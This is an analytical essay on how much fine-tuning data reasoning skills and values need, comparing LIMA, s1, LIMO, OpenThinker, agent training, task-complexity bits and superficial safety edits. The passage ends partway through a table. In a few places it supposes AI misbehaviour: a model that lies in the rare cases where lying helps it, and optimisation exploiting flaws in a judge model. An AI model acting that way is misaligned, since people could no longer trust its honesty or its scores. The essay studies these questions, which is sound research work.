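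SFT did better than many RL projects in the re-scoring. Most of the early attempts to improve DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with RL brought no significant gain. Some RL projects that started from Qwen's mathematics models raised AIME24 scores but not scores on the newer AIME25. LIMR raised its starting model's AIME24 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its AIME25 score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. SFT on a stronger model's traces improved scores on both exams. These results don't show that RL is worse in general, since QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, beat every SFT model built on s1's starting model, scoring 76.3% on AIME24 and 69.0% on AIME25.

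### Had the models seen the questions?

The 2024 exam took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the exam's problems and solutions could have been in the pretraining data. There is good evidence of contamination for MATH500. In 2025 Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On a test published after the model's release, it completed none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is from the same family as s1's starting model, but it is smaller and had extra training on mathematics. The result is still reason enough to put less weight on MATH500 scores.

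Memorized answers can't explain most of the gain on AIME, because the 2025 exam took place after Alibaba had trained the starting model. The gain for s1.1 was 45.6 points on the old exam and 36.0 on the new one, so familiarity might account for up to about ten points. Even that may be too much. QwQ-32B also lost seven points from one exam to the other, and DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost almost twelve, so the 2025 exam may simply be harder for this kind of model. (It was not perfectly fresh either. Its first problem is identical to a question on Quora.)

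Sun and colleagues also checked for memorization with a version of a grade-school test that had altered numbers and added clauses. The fine-tuned models lost about as much accuracy on the altered problems as other well-known models did. So the skill carries over to new problems of a familiar kind.

### Four tiers of difficulty

Sun and colleagues also asked which problems a thousand examples help with. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME24 into four tiers by how well different models did on them. The starting model solves the four easy problems more than half the time, and models with small-scale SFT do the same for the ten medium ones. They classed twelve more as hard and the last four, which almost no model solved, as extremely hard.

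The team then fine-tuned s1's starting model with s1's training settings on datasets of different sizes. The traces were R1's correct solutions to problems drawn evenly from several fields of mathematics. For the largest datasets, the team scored two public models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker2. Both have the same starting model, but their developers chose the data differently.

| Traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
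|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
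| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 100.0% | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 71.7% |

Almost all of the improvement on medium problems comes with the first thousand traces. This is partly true by definition, since a problem counts as medium only if models like s1.1 solve it. But the new models, which trained on different problems, still mastered the same ten medium problems.

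Which field of mathematics the traces came from hardly mattered. The team trained further models on a thousand traces from a single field each, and their AIME24 scores ranged from 51.0% for calculus to 58.6% for geometry. AIME problems don't require calculus, so the calculus traces could not have taught the methods that raised the score by 36 points. The kind of trace mattered much more. On s1's thousand questions, switching from Gemini's traces to R1's raised accuracy on medium problems from 58.8% to 91.3%. Long traces also worked better than short ones.

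On the hard problems, accuracy rises more slowly and keeps rising for longer. Sun and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds roughly the same number of points, until accuracy levels off near 65%. The gains in the table are less regular. Going from 1,000 traces to 10,000 added 24 points, but going from 10,000 to a million added only 12 or 13. The 65% ceiling is also based on a single model, OpenThinker2. OpenThinker, with 114,000 examples, did no better than the team's own model with 5,000, which suggests that differences in the data matter as well as its size. Still, the broad pattern of fast gains on medium problems and slow ones on hard problems appeared again when the team repeated the experiment with the 2025 exam.

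Training on a hundred traces made the model worse, probably because it was too little training. Each model went through its dataset five times in batches of 32, so a hundred traces meant about 16 updates to the model, compared with about 156 for a thousand and more than 3,000 for 20,000. The curve therefore reflects both how many different examples the model sees and how many updates it gets.

A 2026 experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues separates the effect of having more examples from the effect of training longer. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, for 128 passes through 400 traces, and compared it with a model trained for one pass through 51,200 traces. Each model therefore processed 51,200 traces in total, counting repeats. The model trained on the small, repeated dataset scored 12 to 26 points higher on AIME and GPQA tests, so some of the apparent need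 for more data may be a need for more passes through it. However, the comparison doesn't show that 400 traces are as good as 51,200 when a model repeats both, and Sun and colleagues' models made five passes through each of the larger datasets.

### Why hard problems stay hard

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that hard problems have many hidden steps and an error in any of them spoils the answer. If a solution has n steps and each is independently correct with probability s, the whole solution is correct with probability sⁿ. With ten steps, a model that gets each step right 88% of the time solves the problem 28% of the time, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time solves it 66% of the time. The 28% and 66% are about the hard-tier scores for a thousand and a million traces, so under these assumptions a thousandfold increase in data cuts the error rate per step from 12% to 4%.

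To test the idea, the team split two hard problems into sub-questions and asked each eight times. One problem concerns a triangle inscribed in a circle, with tangents at two of its corners. s1.1 scored 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% on its four sub-questions, which multiply to 33%, and it scored 37.5% on the full problem. LIMO's sub-scores multiply to 19%, and it scored 12.5% on the full problem. QwQ-32B's multiply to 87.5%, and it scored 75%. With eight attempts, each success is worth 12.5 points, so all three predictions are within one success of the actual score.

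Yet in both problems one difficult step causes most of the failures, rather than many small risks adding up. The other problem is to find the point inside a tetrahedron that is equally far from all four faces. One sub-question is the tetrahedron's volume, which s1.1 got right in two of eight attempts, LIMO in none and QwQ-32B in all eight. All three models answered the remaining sub-questions perfectly.

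The team describes finding the volume as a heavy calculation with a determinant, a formula that combines all six edge lengths. An easier method uses the fact that opposite edges of this tetrahedron are equal, so the tetrahedron fits exactly inside a box with sides 4, 5 and 8 and takes up a third of the box's volume. A model can therefore fail here because its arithmetic is unreliable or because it doesn't find the easier method.

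Results from repeated attempts suggest that much of the problem is reliability. A model fine-tuned on a thousand geometry traces solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once in 32 attempts. R1, a far larger model, solved the same number in eight attempts. But R1 averaged 78.8% per attempt, compared with 58.6% for the geometry model. Sun and colleagues conclude that small-scale SFT gives a model the potential to solve as many problems as R1 but leaves it much less stable. The comparison of problems solved favors the geometry model, however, because it had four times as many attempts.

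The extremely hard problems seem to require something else. In one, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that the octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to count colorings by their number of blue corners. A suitable rotation always exists for the 93 colorings with three or fewer blue corners and never exists for those with five or more. It exists for 22 of the colorings with exactly four, so the answer is 115 out of 256.

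R1 instead sorted the cases by angle of rotation, which produces many overlapping cases, and got 41 out of 256. The team gave it increasingly explicit hints to choose a method with less calculation, even naming the one to avoid, but it succeeded only when they told it to sort the cases by the arrangement of blue corners. R1 could carry out the steps of the right plan but did not choose that plan on its own. When they asked only about the case of four blue corners, it correctly counted 22.

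Sun and colleagues studied R1 because most small reasoning datasets consist of its traces, and they treat its ability as an upper limit for models that imitate it. They suspect that SFT also makes models rigid. When GPT-4o-mini compared solutions to medium problems for them, it rated about half of the fine-tuned models' solutions almost identical to R1's and the rest mostly similar. This evidence for rigidity is weaker than it seems. They call a human solution completely different from one of these, but both set two sides of a box equal and arrive at the same cubic equation. The models may agree because the problem has one natural solution.

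### Does it matter which thousand?

In tests by Sun and colleagues, a model trained on a thousand randomly drawn examples did about as well on AIME24 as models trained on carefully selected sets. It scored 55.7%, compared with 56.3% for s1.1 and 53.8% for LIMO in the same tests. They also trained a model on problems chosen to closely resemble the exam's medium and hard questions, and it scored 56.0%, only 0.3 points higher than the model trained on random examples.

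On the hard problems alone, targeted selection helped a little. Training on the 90 closest matches to each hard question, about a thousand problems in total, raised accuracy on that tier from 28.4% to 33.6%. Doubling the number of random examples raised it to 38.5%. Deliberately poor selection had a larger effect than targeted selection. Training on a thousand problems chosen to be as unlike the exam as possible gave an overall accuracy of 49.6%, six points below the random set.

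This seems to contradict the s1 experiment, in which a random thousand examples did much worse than the selected thousand. But the s1 pool included subjects other than mathematics and contained many wrong answers. Sun and colleagues drew only on mathematics problems that R1 had solved correctly, so even their random examples came from a good teacher and had checked answers. Under those conditions, further selection seems to add little.

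### What more data buys

The figures from Hochlehnert and colleagues let us compare models at two sizes. Each model in the table started from the seven- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The team behind the OpenThoughts dataset made OpenThinker and its successors.

| Training data | Examples | 7B, AIME24 | 7B, AIME25 | 32B, AIME24 | 32B, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.3% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
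| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 61.3% | 49.0% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 68.5% | 50.3% |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 53.0% | 41.0% | 71.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 66.7% | 57.0% | – | – |

A thousand examples helped the smaller model much less than the larger one. The smaller model gained 6.7 points on AIME24, which is not statistically significant, and 13.7 on AIME25, while the larger model gained 45.6 and 36.0 from the same data. The two had almost the same AIME24 score before fine-tuning, so that score is a poor guide to how much ability a small dataset can bring out in a model.

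More data let OpenThinker3, with seven billion parameters, outscore s1.1, with 32 billion, on both exams. But the amount of data was not the only change. OpenThinker3 had only about a fifth more examples than OpenThinker2 but scored 14 to 16 points higher, probably because the OpenThoughts team had tested many ways of selecting questions and had switched to QwQ-32B as the teacher.

Knowledge is harder to add with this kind of training, and models that have learned to work patiently still need it. Sun and colleagues tested several fine-tuned models on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which require specialized graduate-level knowledge. On questions that ask for an exact answer, the starting model scored 5.6%, s1.1 5.2%, LIMO 7.6% and OpenThinker 9.6%. On multiple-choice questions, the starting model scored 10.3%, s1.1 14.4% and LIMO 13.4%. These gains are much smaller than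 those on AIME, which mostly requires high-school mathematics.

An earlier study had found the same limits with ordinary fine-tuning data. In 2024 Raghavendra and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on increasing numbers of examples. Performance on mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that require combining several facts followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data brought a steady proportional improvement. For mathematics and for combining facts, a handful of examples was enough to give answers the right style, but accuracy kept rising long after that. They also found that suitable fine-tuning made models better at taking in new facts and using them to answer questions.

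Their result exposes a weakness in the evidence for the hypothesis. People who judge answers by general impression may see little improvement beyond the first thousand examples, because the style is already right, even when a test with correct answers would show that the model still has a lot to learn. LIMA relied mostly on general impressions. s1 and LIMO used objective tests, on which a thousand examples brought a large gain, but one well short of what more data could achieve.

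### Training agents

Mathematics problems may be an unusually favorable case, because the model only has to write. An agent also has to run commands or edit files, look at the results, and decide what to do next. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied how much data this takes by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on records of another model completing computer tasks. In one of their main evaluations, a model has to fix 100 real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified so that each project's tests pass.

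Before fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter model fixed 5.3% of the bugs. It fixed 24.3% after training on 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000. The increase from 31,600 to 100,000 examples also raised its score from 7.9% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the same increase added 7.7 points on the bugs, to reach 55.7%, and 5.0 points on the terminal tasks, to reach 26.2%. Neither model's scores had levelled off at 100,000 examples.

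Producing more data didn't always help. When Raoof and colleagues had the teacher attempt the same tasks more often, going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples made no clear difference. Scores kept rising when they instead used a language model to rewrite 997 questions about the Tezos blockchain, which were part of the task set, into more than 21,000 distinct versions. The tasks had apparently lacked variety, and even fairly shallow variety helped, since the rewriting introduced no new underlying problems.

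Selection mattered more here than in Sun and colleagues' experiments. With 10,000 examples from a single source, the score on software bugs ranged from 0% to 32.3% depending on which of 95 sources the tasks came from. The choice of teacher also mattered. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the candidate teachers at these tasks, but its traces produced the weakest student. Traces from GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, worked best overall. Keeping only longer traces, those with at least five rounds of action, raised the bug-fixing score from 19.3% to 24.7%, even when both training sets had the same number of tokens.

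LIMI ("less is more for intelligent agency"), a 2025 project from the group behind LIMO, suggests the opposite. Its team fine-tuned Zhipu's GLM-4.5 on only 78 examples, each a record of long collaborative work. The model's score on AgencyBench, a test from the same group, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on another dataset, with 10,000 examples, gave a score of 47.8%.

The starting models may explain why the two results differ. LIMI fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a very large model that Zhipu had already trained to act as an agent. Raoof and colleagues' Qwen3 models still had to learn to act as agents, and their teacher was GLM-4.5's successor, GLM-4.7. LIMI's comparison with 10,000 examples also has the same weakness as LIMO's with larger datasets, since the two sets differ in kind as well as size. It shows that 78 good examples can beat 10,000 less suitable ones, but not that 78 are enough to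 teach a model the work.

### How other models got further

The limits that Sun and colleagues found apply to one way of training, in which a mid-sized model imitates a fixed set of traces, and other models exceeded them in the same tests. QwQ-32B, which is the same size as s1 but was trained by Alibaba with large-scale RL, scored 70.8% on the hard tier. STILL-3, which can run Python code as it reasons, scored 72.9% on the hard tier and 25.0% on the extremely hard one. Running code directly addresses unreliable arithmetic and makes it practical to list hundreds of cases, a task in which reasoning in words would go wrong.

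RL also let Raoof and colleagues train a slightly better agent with less data. They first fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples and then used RL on about 5,000 tasks, rewarding it when its work passed the tests. Its score on software bugs rose from 23.7% to 35.7% during RL. Its average over seven benchmarks reached 27.9%, slightly above the 27.4% of the model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples. RL without the fine-tuning left the model at 1.0% on the bugs, because it succeeded too rarely for RL to have much to strengthen. A modest number of demonstrations can therefore make later training possible, even if it leaves the model far from expert.

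Models from the leading laboratories soon began solving problems in AIME24's extremely hard tier as well. In spring 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0% on the exam. The 26 problems outside that tier account for only 86.7% of the score, so Gemini must have solved some of the other four. That summer, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved at the time, but systems working on research mathematics have since gone beyond that level of difficulty.

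## How should the cost of a skill or a value be counted?

LIMA used a thousand examples to teach an assistant's manner, and s1 used a thousand to teach mathematical reasoning. If cost is counted in examples, the skill and the manner are equal. But an example can be a paragraph or several pages long, and it can be written by a volunteer on a web forum or by a model that took millions of samples to train. Neither team converted its data into a unit that fits both projects. Their published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the comparison, and the result depends heavily on the unit.

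### Tokens, updates and computation

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the average length of the prompts and responses from each of its sources. Multiplying these averages by the number of examples gives about 258,000 tokens for 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of web forums; 365,000 for 200 how-to articles from wikiHow; 46,000 for 150 stories and poems from Reddit; 75,000 for 200 examples written by the team; and 16,000 for 50 examples from a collection of language tasks. The total is about 760,000 tokens, close to the paper's rounded figure of 750,000.

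s1K has 4.7 million tokens, so by this measure the reasoning data cost about six times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues list 560,000 tokens for its 109 geometry examples alone, three-quarters as much text as in all of LIMA. LIMO's total is less certain. Ye and colleagues limited training examples to 16,384 tokens, so their 817 examples supplied at most 13.4 million.

The extra length of s1's traces contributed to its score, which fell sharply when its team cut them at 4,096 tokens. LIMA's team had trimmed its texts at 2,048 tokens.

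Training also goes through each example several times. The s1 team made five passes, so its model processed 23.5 million tokens. LIMA's team made fifteen passes but kept a version from between the fifth and the tenth, chosen by reading responses to 50 held-out prompts. By then the model had processed between 3.75 and 7.5 million tokens.

The difference almost disappears if the unit is computation. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. LIMA's model had 65 billion parameters and processed 11.25 million tokens over the full fifteen passes, for a product of 7.3 × 10¹⁷. For s1, 32 billion parameters and 23.5 million tokens give 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

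| | LIMA | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the dataset | about 750,000 | 4.7 million |
| Tokens processed, up to the version kept | 3.75 to 7.5 million | 23.5 million |
| Updates to the model, up to the version kept | about 160 to 310 | 315 |
| Parameters × tokens, full run | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The reasoning run was as large as the assistant run or six times as large, depending on the unit, and both were tiny in either unit. If the asymmetry claim is that values take orders of magnitude less training than capabilities, a factor of six is much too small to support it.

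The reasoning skill requires extra text each time the model uses it, whereas a polite answer need not be longer than a rude one. s1 writes about 7,000 thinking tokens for each AIME problem, so in fewer than 700 problems it writes as much text as its whole training set contains.

### Work that came before the thousand examples

The figure of a thousand examples leaves out other data and computation that went into s1. Gemini generated traces for all 59,029 questions in the pool, averaging 3,600 thinking tokens each. That is about 212 million tokens, 45 times as many as the team kept. To filter the questions by difficulty, the team also ran some 100,000 attempts by Qwen models and had Claude grade them. It set aside another 90 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 for development.

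LIMO's selection process was even larger. A mathematics model with seven billion parameters attempted tens of millions of problems, and the team threw out those it solved within a few tries. R1, one of R1's distilled models and several others then attempted the rest repeatedly, and the team kept only the problems that even these models often failed to solve. If the original pool held just ten million problems, the team kept one in 12,000.

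Training the teacher models took even more resources. R1, which supplied traces for both s1.1 and LIMO, needed RL on millions of samples. Ye and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they attribute the two-year gap between LIMA and LIMO partly to the wait for models that reason at length. LIMA's examples could have been collected at any time since the forums opened, but long traces full of checks and false starts were rare before reasoning models existed.

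LIMA's examples came largely from people, but they too depended on earlier work. Forum users wrote the answers, and other users voted on them. The team took only top answers with a score of at least 10, then dropped those that were too short, too long or in the first person. Its wikiHow articles came from a heavily moderated site with more than 240,000 articles. Volunteers did much of the work for LIMA that Gemini and R1 did for s1 and LIMO, and the count of a thousand examples leaves out their work too.

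LIMA also fine-tuned a raw pretrained model, while s1 and LIMO fine-tuned one that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, so their thousand examples were only the last part of its training. Ye and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. They argue that LIMA could rely on general text, whereas LIMO needed a model pretrained on much more mathematics.

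The cost of a reasoning skill depends on which developer is acquiring it. s1 and LIMO are good evidence that a developer who can already get traces from R1 can add the skill at very little cost. For the first developer to create the skill, the cost also includes the RL that produced the teacher. A defender of the asymmetry claim can therefore fairly reply that the examples in s1 and LIMO were easy to get only because someone else had already trained a model with the skill, whereas the teachers for an assistant's manner were ordinary people.

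But the reply works only if values are counted the same way, and LIMA is a poor guide to how much data they need. Only 13 of its 1,000 examples show the assistant declining a harmful request. The rest teach it to answer helpfully and in a consistent tone. If the 13 are as long as the other examples the team wrote, they contain about 5,000 tokens. That is very little data, but it also had little effect, since the model still gave unsafe responses to four of ten malicious requests. Instilling a dependable value may take much more data than the 1,000 examples LIMA used mainly to teach a manner of answering.

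### Counting bits

Examples, tokens and adapter sizes all measure how much someone added to a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) puts them on one scale, the length of the shortest computer program that does a task well.

They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, a set of possible outputs, and a rule that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the rule gives 1 to "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. Task complexity then comes in two forms:

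- C(T, d) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d on the task.
- C(T, d | M) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d when it may also use the weights of model M.

A program that solves word problems from scratch has to contain all the information about English and arithmetic that it uses, so C(T, d) is presumably enormous. A program that can call a pretrained model may need only a few instructions. The difference, C(T, d) − C(T, d | M), is the amount of information the model contributes. This cannot exceed the compressed size of the model by more than a small constant, because a program without access to the model could simply include a compressed copy of it.

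In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. Raghavendra and colleagues object that accuracy keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition includes the required score d, so a task can be simple to do fairly well and complex to do very well.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper bound on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs in three ways.

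One kind of program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The program stores the examples in compressed form, using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes almost no space. The team's largest training set, with 395,000 worked mathematics problems, compresses to about 30 million bits, or roughly 76 bits per problem.

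Another kind of program contains a trained adapter, usually stored at 16 bits per number. The last kind contains a compressed prompt, with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and does not change the model's weights. The team counted the Python script in each program's length but not standard software libraries. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

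Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 72.2%. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. At that length the program is most likely a prompt, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If so, the prompt takes only about 650 bits, less than an ordinary English sentence without compression.

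Getting from there to 78.4%, a gain of six points, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long as the one that gained the first 40 points or more. Even the largest programs did not improve much on that. The number of bits needed for the skill therefore depends on the score required.

Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. The thirteen-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained would count as 208 bits plus a script, and the RL that found those thirteen numbers would not be counted. Bits are therefore a poor measure of the effort needed to supply what a model lacks, though they are a good measure of how much it lacks. They cannot settle the dispute over R1's training because the total does not include R1.

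### Mathematics against instruction following

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far by measuring both a skill and instruction following, which is closer to an assistant's manner, on the same models. They tested the skill with GSM8K and instruction following with IFEval, which combines ordinary requests with rules that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. The table gives the best score they reached from each pretrained model and the length of the program that reached it.

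| Model | Test | Best score | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.6% | 5 million |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval (instructions) | 68.5% | 25 million |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.4% | 50 billion |
| SmolLM3 3B | IFEval (instructions) | 49.6% | little over 10 million |

Mathematics required one-fifth of the resources that instruction following did for Olmo3-7B, but up to 5,000 times as much for SmolLM3. Taken at face value, these results would support the asymmetry claim for SmolLM3 and contradict it for Olmo3-7B.

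The SmolLM3 figure for mathematics is probably far too high. The model has about three billion parameters, which take up roughly 50 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the winning program seems to have stored a complete new copy of the weights. The team produced such copies by fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the same training should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter. The team tried programs that train on the full dataset, but with different learning rates, which may be why none of them matched the best score. With a bound of around 30 million bits, mathematics would take SmolLM3 about three times as many bits as instruction following, and a better search could change the order again.

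All the other figures are upper bounds too, and nobody knows how loose they are. When one bound is five times another, the underlying complexities could still be equal or in the opposite order, so the results don't show which of the two tasks is less complex. They do show that both need little information compared with pretraining, for which the SmolLM3 developers used about 32 terabytes of text.

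The best scores are not comparable either. A version of Olmo3-7B that started from random weights reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K but 26.6% on IFEval, because meaningless text can still satisfy instructions such as avoiding commas. Pretraining and adaptation together therefore added about 67 points in mathematics and 42 in instruction following. The definition of task complexity does not determine which mathematics score is equivalent to 68.5% on IFEval.

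Starting from post-trained models dramatically changed the program length needed. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain on either test, partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which used tens of billions of tokens. s1 and LIMO also started from a post-trained model, so much of what they seemed to gain from a thousand examples may have come from that earlier training. The same would be true of a small dataset that gave a finished assistant a new value.

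IFEval is also a poor measure of values, because a model can follow an instruction to write in lowercase while giving dishonest or dangerous advice. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose it because judging responses by hand is expensive and judging them with another model is unreliable. They avoid calling their adapted models "aligned" to prevent confusion with AI safety. Even this training set depended on an expensive teacher, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RL to obey such rules. The teacher wrote ten responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the correct ones.

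### Is safety behavior more superficial than reasoning?

A different measure comes closer to values. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version lies in the last step of computation. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its output layer, a grid of weights W, then computes Wh, which gives a score for every possible next token. They kept everything up to h as it was in the pretrained model and trained a change to W alone, to make the model's next-token probabilities match those of the chat version.

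They call whatever this recovers "superficial knowledge" because the edited model can choose different words but can't process the text differently. They tested mathematics on GSM8K and safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The safety figures below are the percentage of responses that received the worst of five harmfulness ratings.

| Model | Maths: pretrained | Maths: new output layer | Maths: chat version | Harmful: pretrained | Harmful: new output layer | Harmful: chat version |
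|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 92% | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 29% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered between 93% and 100% of the improvement in safety but only 25% to 62% of the improvement in mathematics. For example, when asked for the total price of several boxes of pastries, the edited Llama model laid out its work step by step like the chat version and multiplied correctly. But it then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

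Chen and colleagues also found that the pretrained and chat versions differ most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and that a new output layer removes nearly all of the difference there. This may explain the safety result, because a response that begins with an apology and a refusal tends to continue that way, while a calculation can go wrong at any point. A related version of the edit, which adjusts the token scores and was learned from the 7B chat model, also worked on the pretrained 13B model, reducing harmful responses from 80% to 0%. Its effect on the larger model's mathematics was again partial, with a rise from 6.6% to 16.8%.

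This measurement supports the asymmetry claim better than the others, because it compares safety and reasoning in the same models with the same method. But it has several weaknesses.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this measure because they see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a change to the output layer can bring it out. When they trained just the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than those from their other methods. In Llama 2 7B, the output layer has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. An edit of that size, which the measure counts as superficial, is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the prompt program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% in mathematics.

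The safety test was also easier to pass than the mathematics test. Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on 421 AdvBench requests, along with questions from the other tests, and then measured safety on another 100 AdvBench requests. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, even if it could not tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Also, a model that gave no unsafe answers to the 100 requests could still have a true rate of unsafe answers of up to about 3%.

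A third test in the study suggests that values should not all be treated alike. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The team counted only answers that were both true and informative, so refusing to answer did not help. This is closer to a test of honesty, although it also depends on knowledge. The new output layer recovered 78% of the gain on Llama 2, more than in mathematics but less than in safety, and about 74% on Mistral and Qwen. If honesty requires a model to work out what is true, it may require changes as deep in the model as reasoning does.

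Finally, a superficial change can still take a lot of training to find. Chen and colleagues' output layer learned from a chat model already trained extensively on human preferences, so their method shows where in the model the result can be stored but gives little evidence of how much data it took to produce. For comparison, they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 models on LIMA's thousand examples. Harmful responses rose from 66% to 84% in the smaller model and from 80% to 82% in the larger one. The same data did reduce harmful responses on Mistral and Qwen, but only from 92% to 68% and from 29% to 17%. Safety was easy to copy from a model that already had it, just as s1 easily copied reasoning from Gemini, but LIMA's thousand examples did not produce it.

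### What a test of values in bits would need

Task complexity could in principle be applied to a value, since a task is a set of situations and a way to score what the model does in them. Choosing the situations is harder than it is for mathematics. They would have to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, dangerous requests that sound harmless, and work where cheating or flattery would get a better result. Otherwise, a program that teaches the model a few stock phrases would pass.

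Using an average score is also a problem. Suppose a model is honest in 99% of situations and lies in the 1% where lying helps it. A short program might be enough to reach that 99% score, but few people would say the model values honesty. The test would have to give such situations much more weight than they have in ordinary use, or require a score very close to 100%. The results on GSM8K suggest that this could make the required program far longer, because the last few points there took hundreds of times more program length than all the earlier ones.

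A fair comparison would measure the value and the skill on the same pretrained model, using the same search methods and equal effort. Raw scores on the two aren't comparable, so it could instead compare how many bits each needs to reach half of its achievable gain, 90% of it, and so on. If the value needed far fewer bits at every level, and better searches did not close the gap, that would be evidence for the asymmetry claim.

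Task complexity takes the scoring rule as given, so it leaves out the information needed to specify that rule. For mathematics the rule is an answer key, and for IFEval it is a few lines of code. For honesty or kindness, someone has to judge each response, and the judges may disagree or be fooled. If a trained model does the judging, it adds billions of bits and makes mistakes that the search for a short program will exploit. Leaving the scoring rule out of both counts therefore understates how much information values require relative to mathematics.

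## What do equally small datasets do to a model's values?

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the approach of s1 and LIMO to a value, safety. They reasoned that a small, carefully chosen dataset might improve a model's safety as it can improve its mathematics. Their dataset, STAR-1, has 1,000 examples that teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests.

### A thousand safety examples

The selection was about as strict as s1's. Wang and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm or violations of privacy, and had R1 reason about each request given the relevant policy. GPT-4o then scored whether each response was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether its reasoning was coherent. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all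 three. The team cut these to 1,000, keeping a mix of sources and kinds of harm.

It then fine-tuned five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The safety figures below are the average share of safe responses on four tests, and the reasoning figures are averages over five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
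|---|---|---|---|---|
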